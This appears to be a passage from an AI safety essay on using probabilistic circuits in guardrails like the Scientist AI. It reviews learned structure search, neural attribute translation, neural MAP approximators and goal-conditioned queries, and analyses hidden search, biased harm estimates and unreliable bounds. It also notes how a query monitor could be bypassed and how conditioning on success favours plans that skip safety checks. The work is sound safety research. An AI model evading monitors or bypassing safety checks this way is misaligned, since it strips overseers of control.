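A circuit can answer marginal and conditional queries without an inference network, but a complete system must also choose a circuit, turn raw data into values for the circuit's variables, and handle questions that a single pass through the circuit can't answer. Engineers could give any of these tasks to a neural network. Training would then score that network on a problem it can't solve exactly, which is the situation that first raised the worry about hidden search. Planning can also enter through the questions people ask, or through data about people who plan.

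### Choosing the circuit

Even a few dozen variables allow too many circuit structures to compare them all, so LearnSPN, a standard algorithm, builds one greedily. It uses a product node to separate groups of variables that look independent, clusters the data to form a sum node, and repeats this on each part until only single variables remain. This search is explicit because people wrote it, but it never revisits an early split that turns out to be bad.

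*SymCircuit*, from March 2026, replaces the greedy algorithm with a transformer that writes out a circuit as a sequence of tokens, such as "sum node with two children". A grammar blocks any token that would break smoothness or decomposability, so every finished sequence is a valid circuit. Training has three steps:

1. The transformer learns to imitate circuits from LearnSPN.
2. It generates circuits of its own. A separate procedure fits each circuit's weights, and the reward is the average log-likelihood of the training data.
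3. Reinforcement learning makes the choices in high-reward circuits more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation stage.

The grammar largely determines every token except the choice of sum nodes, so the final version updates the transformer only on those choices. This version beat the previous version's best score after evaluating 120 circuits instead of 4,000.

With $N$ training examples and a penalty of strength $\alpha$, the ideal outcome of this training is to generate each structure $S$ with probability

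$$\pi^*(S) \propto P_0(S)\; p(D \mid S)^{1/(N\alpha)}$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution after the imitation stage. If $\alpha = 1/N$, the exponent is 1 and the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The transformer would then be sampling from a posterior over circuits, much as the Scientist AI's world model is meant to sample from a posterior over theories. (The likelihood here uses each circuit's fitted weights, while a full Bayesian treatment would average over possible weights.)

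In the experiments the exponent was only about 0.006. Suppose one structure fits the data better than another by 0.01 nats per example. With 16,181 examples, the odds in its favour would be about $10^{70}$ to 1 with an exponent of 1, but they are only 2.7 to 1 under the target used in these experiments.

The two test datasets were NLTCS, a survey, and Plants, which records which plants occur together. These are the log-likelihoods in nats per test example, where higher is better:

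| Dataset | Variables | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | LearnSPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLTCS | 16 | −6.229 | −6.105 | −6.093 |
| Plants | 69 | −16.43 | −15.77 | −12.98 |

Reinforcement learning closed about 91% of the gap to LearnSPN on the smaller dataset and 19% on the larger one, where the run was still improving when it ended. So far, the learned search has been no more accurate than LearnSPN's hand-written search.

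If a later version did better, the worry about hidden search would apply to it, since no transformer can compute a posterior over so many structures. But the transformer only builds the circuit and never receives a query, and anyone can test the circuit on new data. The remaining danger is that the transformer could still be biased in choosing among circuits that score almost equally well. In the earlier example of a rare warning sign, understating the chance of harm by a factor of 300 worsened the score by only 0.002 bits per case, so a circuit with that error would receive almost the same reward as one without it. A neural teacher that supplies a circuit's starting weights could introduce a similar bias.

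One safeguard is to build several circuits by different methods and compare their answers to safety-relevant queries. This multiplies the training required, and all the methods might miss the same thing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with neural generators of theories, which may never produce some of the best ones. They suggest having the system also evaluate all the theories that human scientists have already proposed. Researchers had tried such generators only on theories in specific domains, with descriptions short enough for a fairly small network to produce.

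### Turning raw data into variables

A circuit has a fixed list of variables, so something has to translate a photograph or a paragraph into values for them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, split image classification this way. A neural network estimates named attributes of the image, such as the shape, colour and symbol of a road sign. A circuit over the attributes and the class $Y$ then supplies the probability of each class:

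$$P(Y \mid \text{image}) = \sum_{a_1, \dots, a_K} P_{\text{circuit}}(Y \mid a_1, \dots, a_K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{network}}(a_k \mid \text{image})$$

Suppose a camera watches the garden, and the only attribute is whether the grass is wet. In the original garden table, the probability of rain is 0.536 if the grass is wet and 0.023 if it is dry. If the network gives wet grass a probability of 0.9, the probability of rain comes out as $0.9 \times 0.536 + 0.1 \times 0.023$, or about 0.48. If the correct probability of wet grass was 0.2, the answer should have been $0.2 \times 0.536 + 0.8 \times 0.023$, or about 0.13. The circuit's calculation is exact in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that the whole system's error is at most a linear combination of the errors of its two parts, and an exact circuit leaves the network's error in that bound.

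The formula assumes that the attributes contain all the information in the image that is relevant to the class, and that they are independent once the image is known. Chen and colleagues consider these assumptions mild, but they can fail. For example, a blurred photograph might be equally likely to show a red circle or a blue square. Treating colour and shape as independent would then give half the probability to red squares and blue circles.

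They first train the network on labelled attributes, so its task is well defined. In the last stage, they train the network and the circuit together to predict the class. This improves performance, but it also rewards the network for any attribute probabilities that lead to the right class, even if they misdescribe the image. Engineers could skip this stage and keep testing the network against labelled images, but they would lose some accuracy and have to do a lot of labelling.

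The Scientist AI would need a much more general translation. Its variables are statements in natural language, mathematics or code, and it can have any number of them. A circuit can't have a leaf for every possible statement, so its designers would have to choose in advance which ones to include, and nobody could query it about a hazard they left out. A network could match each new statement to one of those, but this matching often requires inference itself. For example, "The lawn squelched underfoot" suggests wet grass, but how strongly depends on the context.

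Bengio and colleagues haven't solved the translation problem either, since they state what the translation must achieve but leave the algorithm for later. By default, the translation records a source's claim only as something the source said. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ says the Earth is accelerating upward, and leave the truth of that claim as a separate variable to infer. A circuit could do the same with one variable for whether the source made the claim and another for whether the claim is true. This would add many variables, and the circuit would also have to model how reliable each source is.

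### Letting a network write the weights

Some designs use a neural network to generate the circuit's weights. The effect on exact inference depends on whether the network takes the current case as input.

*HyperSPNs*, by Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2021), uses a neural network to generate a circuit's weights, with the aim of reducing overfitting. The network's inputs are learned vectors, one for each block of weights. It receives no evidence, so it can't run a search on a particular case. Once training ends, the weights are constants, so the result is an ordinary circuit with exact marginals over all its variables. For one circuit with 1,000 variables, about 50,000 learned numbers generate roughly a million weights. The method worked better than weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, on 18 of 20 benchmark datasets. Engineers could save the generated weights and delete the network,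 but they would lose the memory savings.

A conditional circuit is different because its weights depend on an input $x$. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) defines it as

$$p(y \mid x) = q(y;\, \Theta = g(x))$$

where $g$ is a neural network and $\Theta$ stands for all the circuit's parameters. In the earlier *Conditional Sum-Product Networks* (2019), a network sets the sum weights and possibly the leaves. With $x$ fixed, the circuit can compute any marginal over the variables in $y$. But it has no distribution over $x$, so it can't sum out a missing part of the input or reason backwards from $y$ to $x$. Probabilistic neural circuits make a similar trade at individual sum nodes.

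The multi-byte text system of Grivas and colleagues is a conditional circuit, where $x$ is all the text so far and $y$ is the next few bytes. The neural networks do all the computation that relates those bytes to the earlier text, and nothing restricts the procedure that training can produce in them.

In the extreme case, $y$ could be a single yes-or-no variable for harm. The circuit would then be one leaf whose probability the network sets. It would be smooth, decomposable and exact, but the network would have done all the inference. To judge a conditional circuit, we therefore need to know which variables are in $y$ and which are in $x$. Moving variables from $x$ into $y$ lets the circuit do more of the reasoning exactly, but it must then represent their relationships itself, and it may fit the data less well.

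### Handing hard queries to a network

MAP and marginal MAP queries are NP-hard for most circuits, so *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* (Arya, Rahman and Gogate, 2024) trains a neural network to approximate the answers, using the circuit itself as the training signal.

In the earlier mixture over rain and wind, the most probable state is rain with wind. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each variable, say 0.9 for rain and 0.6 for wind. The circuit's inputs are then 0.9 for "rain", 0.1 for "no rain", 0.6 for "wind" and 0.4 for "no wind". One pass through the circuit gives 0.33, and training adjusts the network to raise this value. Rounding 0.9 and 0.6 to 1 gives rain with wind, which has probability 0.36.

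The circuit can generate as many training cases as needed, so nobody has to solve hard queries to label them. On benchmark datasets, the network found better answers than three fast approximations in common use. It handles only the one choice of evidence and query variables made before training. *A Neural Network Approach for Efficiently Answering Most Probable Explanation Queries* (2024), by the same researchers, removes this restriction for MAP queries by training one network for any division of the variables.

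Of all the components discussed here, this network probably faces the strongest pressure toward hidden search, because it must find the best of exponentially many candidates in a limited number of steps, and training scores only the result. A pass through the circuit gives the exact probability of the assignment the network proposes. But if an engineer asks for the most probable route to an accident and the network proposes one with probability 0.001, the pass won't reveal another route with probability 0.05.

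An explicit search can prove that no better answer exists. Branch-and-bound fixes variables one at a time and computes an upper bound on the probability of any answer in each branch. It discards a branch if this bound is below the probability of the best answer found so far. Exact versions exist for marginal MAP on circuits, but Arya and colleagues note that they can be quite slow.

Networks can speed up an explicit search without replacing it. In *Learning to Condition* (2025), a network suggests variables to fix before the search begins, which simplifies the problem but can exclude the best answer. *Learning to Bound* (Vyas, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict upper bounds for MAP queries. These bounds can be 5 to 10 times tighter than a standard method's, and each takes milliseconds to compute. The paper uses graphical models, but the idea could carry over to circuits.

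If a predicted bound is too low, the search could discard the branch with the best answer. Vyas and colleagues measure the network's errors on held-out cases and add a correction so that each bound is valid with a chosen probability. However, the guarantee covers each bound separately, so if each is valid with probability 99% and the best answer lies 50 decisions deep, the chance of at least one invalid bound along the way could be as high as 50%. Vyas and colleagues also lower some corrections to stop bounds from rising as the search goes deeper, which could make those bounds less reliable than intended.

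The safer option is to use the network only to choose which branches to explore first, and never to discard a branch based on the network's bounds. The answer is then exact if the search finishes, but on a large problem it may not. A guardrail that only needs the probability of harm given a proposed action can avoid this difficulty by not accepting MAP queries.

### Conditioning on a goal

Even without a neural network, a circuit can do some planning through an ordinary conditional query. Suppose the people in a dataset took action $a$ 90% of the time and action $b$ 10% of the time. Action $a$ succeeds with probability 0.1 and $b$ with probability 0.8. Given success, the probability of $b$ is

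$$P(b \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47$$

A system that drew its action from this posterior would succeed 43% of the time, compared with 17% for the people in the data. Ten such choices in a row give 1,024 possible plans, and a single pass sums over all of them.

Conditioning on success once does not fully optimize the choice of action. Action $b$ is always the better choice, but $a$ keeps a probability of 0.53 because it was so common in the data. Repeating the step brings the result closer to the best choice. If 0.47 becomes the new prior for $b$, conditioning on success again raises it to 0.88, and a third round raises it to 0.98. When the choices interact, each round generally requires multiplying circuits, so the computation required can grow quickly.

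In a predictable world, one round may be enough. If every plan is certain either to succeed or to fail, conditioning on success leaves only plans that work, so any plan drawn from the posterior will do. Chance makes this less reliable, because conditioning on success also conditions on good luck. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that marginal inference gives an upper bound on the value the best policy can achieve.

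Goal-directed use of an exact model therefore takes little computation. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. They also warn that asking for plans could bring back the danger of harmful intermediate goals. For example, suppose 1% of recorded plans bypass a safety check, and 90% of those succeed, compared with 5% of the rest. Conditioning the circuit on success raises the probability that a plan bypasses the check from 1% to 15%. Adding "no harm" to the evidence could lower that probability, but only if the circuit has a variable for that kind of harm.

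This goal is visible in the query, where "success" appears as evidence, unlike a goal inside a hidden search. Engineers could log every query and block those that infer actions from later outcomes, but that would also block useful questions, such as which treatments were common among patients who recovered. A user could also easily get around the block by asking for the probability of success under each of a thousand plans and choosing the best one outside the model. A guardrail has to answer questions of the same form, so a monitor would need to examine the pattern of queries and how the answers are used.

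The 2026 design puts any planning in separate code that people can audit, and the Predictor checks proposed actions for harm. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover the safety of agents built this way.

### Learning from data about agents

A world model has to predict people and programs that have goals, and a circuit can do this with a hidden variable for the goal. Suppose half of all gardeners want a green lawn and run the sprinkler on 90% of dry days, while the other half want to save water and run it on 10%. If a gardener runs the sprinkler on two dry days in a row, the probability that they want a green lawn is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and the probability that they will run it on the next dry day is about 0.89.

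This calculation predicts a gardener's behaviour without choosing an action to reach a goal, and Bengio and colleagues want the same to be true of their Predictor. But if engineers connected the circuit's samples to a real sprinkler, the system would behave like the gardeners in the data and in effect adopt their goals. Keeping the samples away from anything that can act would prevent this, but then the circuit couldn't be used as a controller.

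As with chess, the size of the circuit limits how much planning it can reproduce. Suppose the data show schedulers solving timetable problems that are NP-hard in general. A small circuit that gave the right probabilities for every such problem would provide a fast way to solve them all, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. A small circuit trained on these records would therefore have to rely on rough regularities, such as which classes usually meet in the morning.

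This limit makes it harder for a circuit to contain a sophisticated planner, but it also makes the circuit a weaker guardrail. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A circuit that can't represent a ten-step attack may give the first step a low probability of harm, even though it computes that probability exactly. Engineers could add a planner, written in ordinary code, that searches for possible attacks for the circuit to evaluate. People could inspect this search, but it would take time on every query and would miss any attack that the circuit's variables can't describe.
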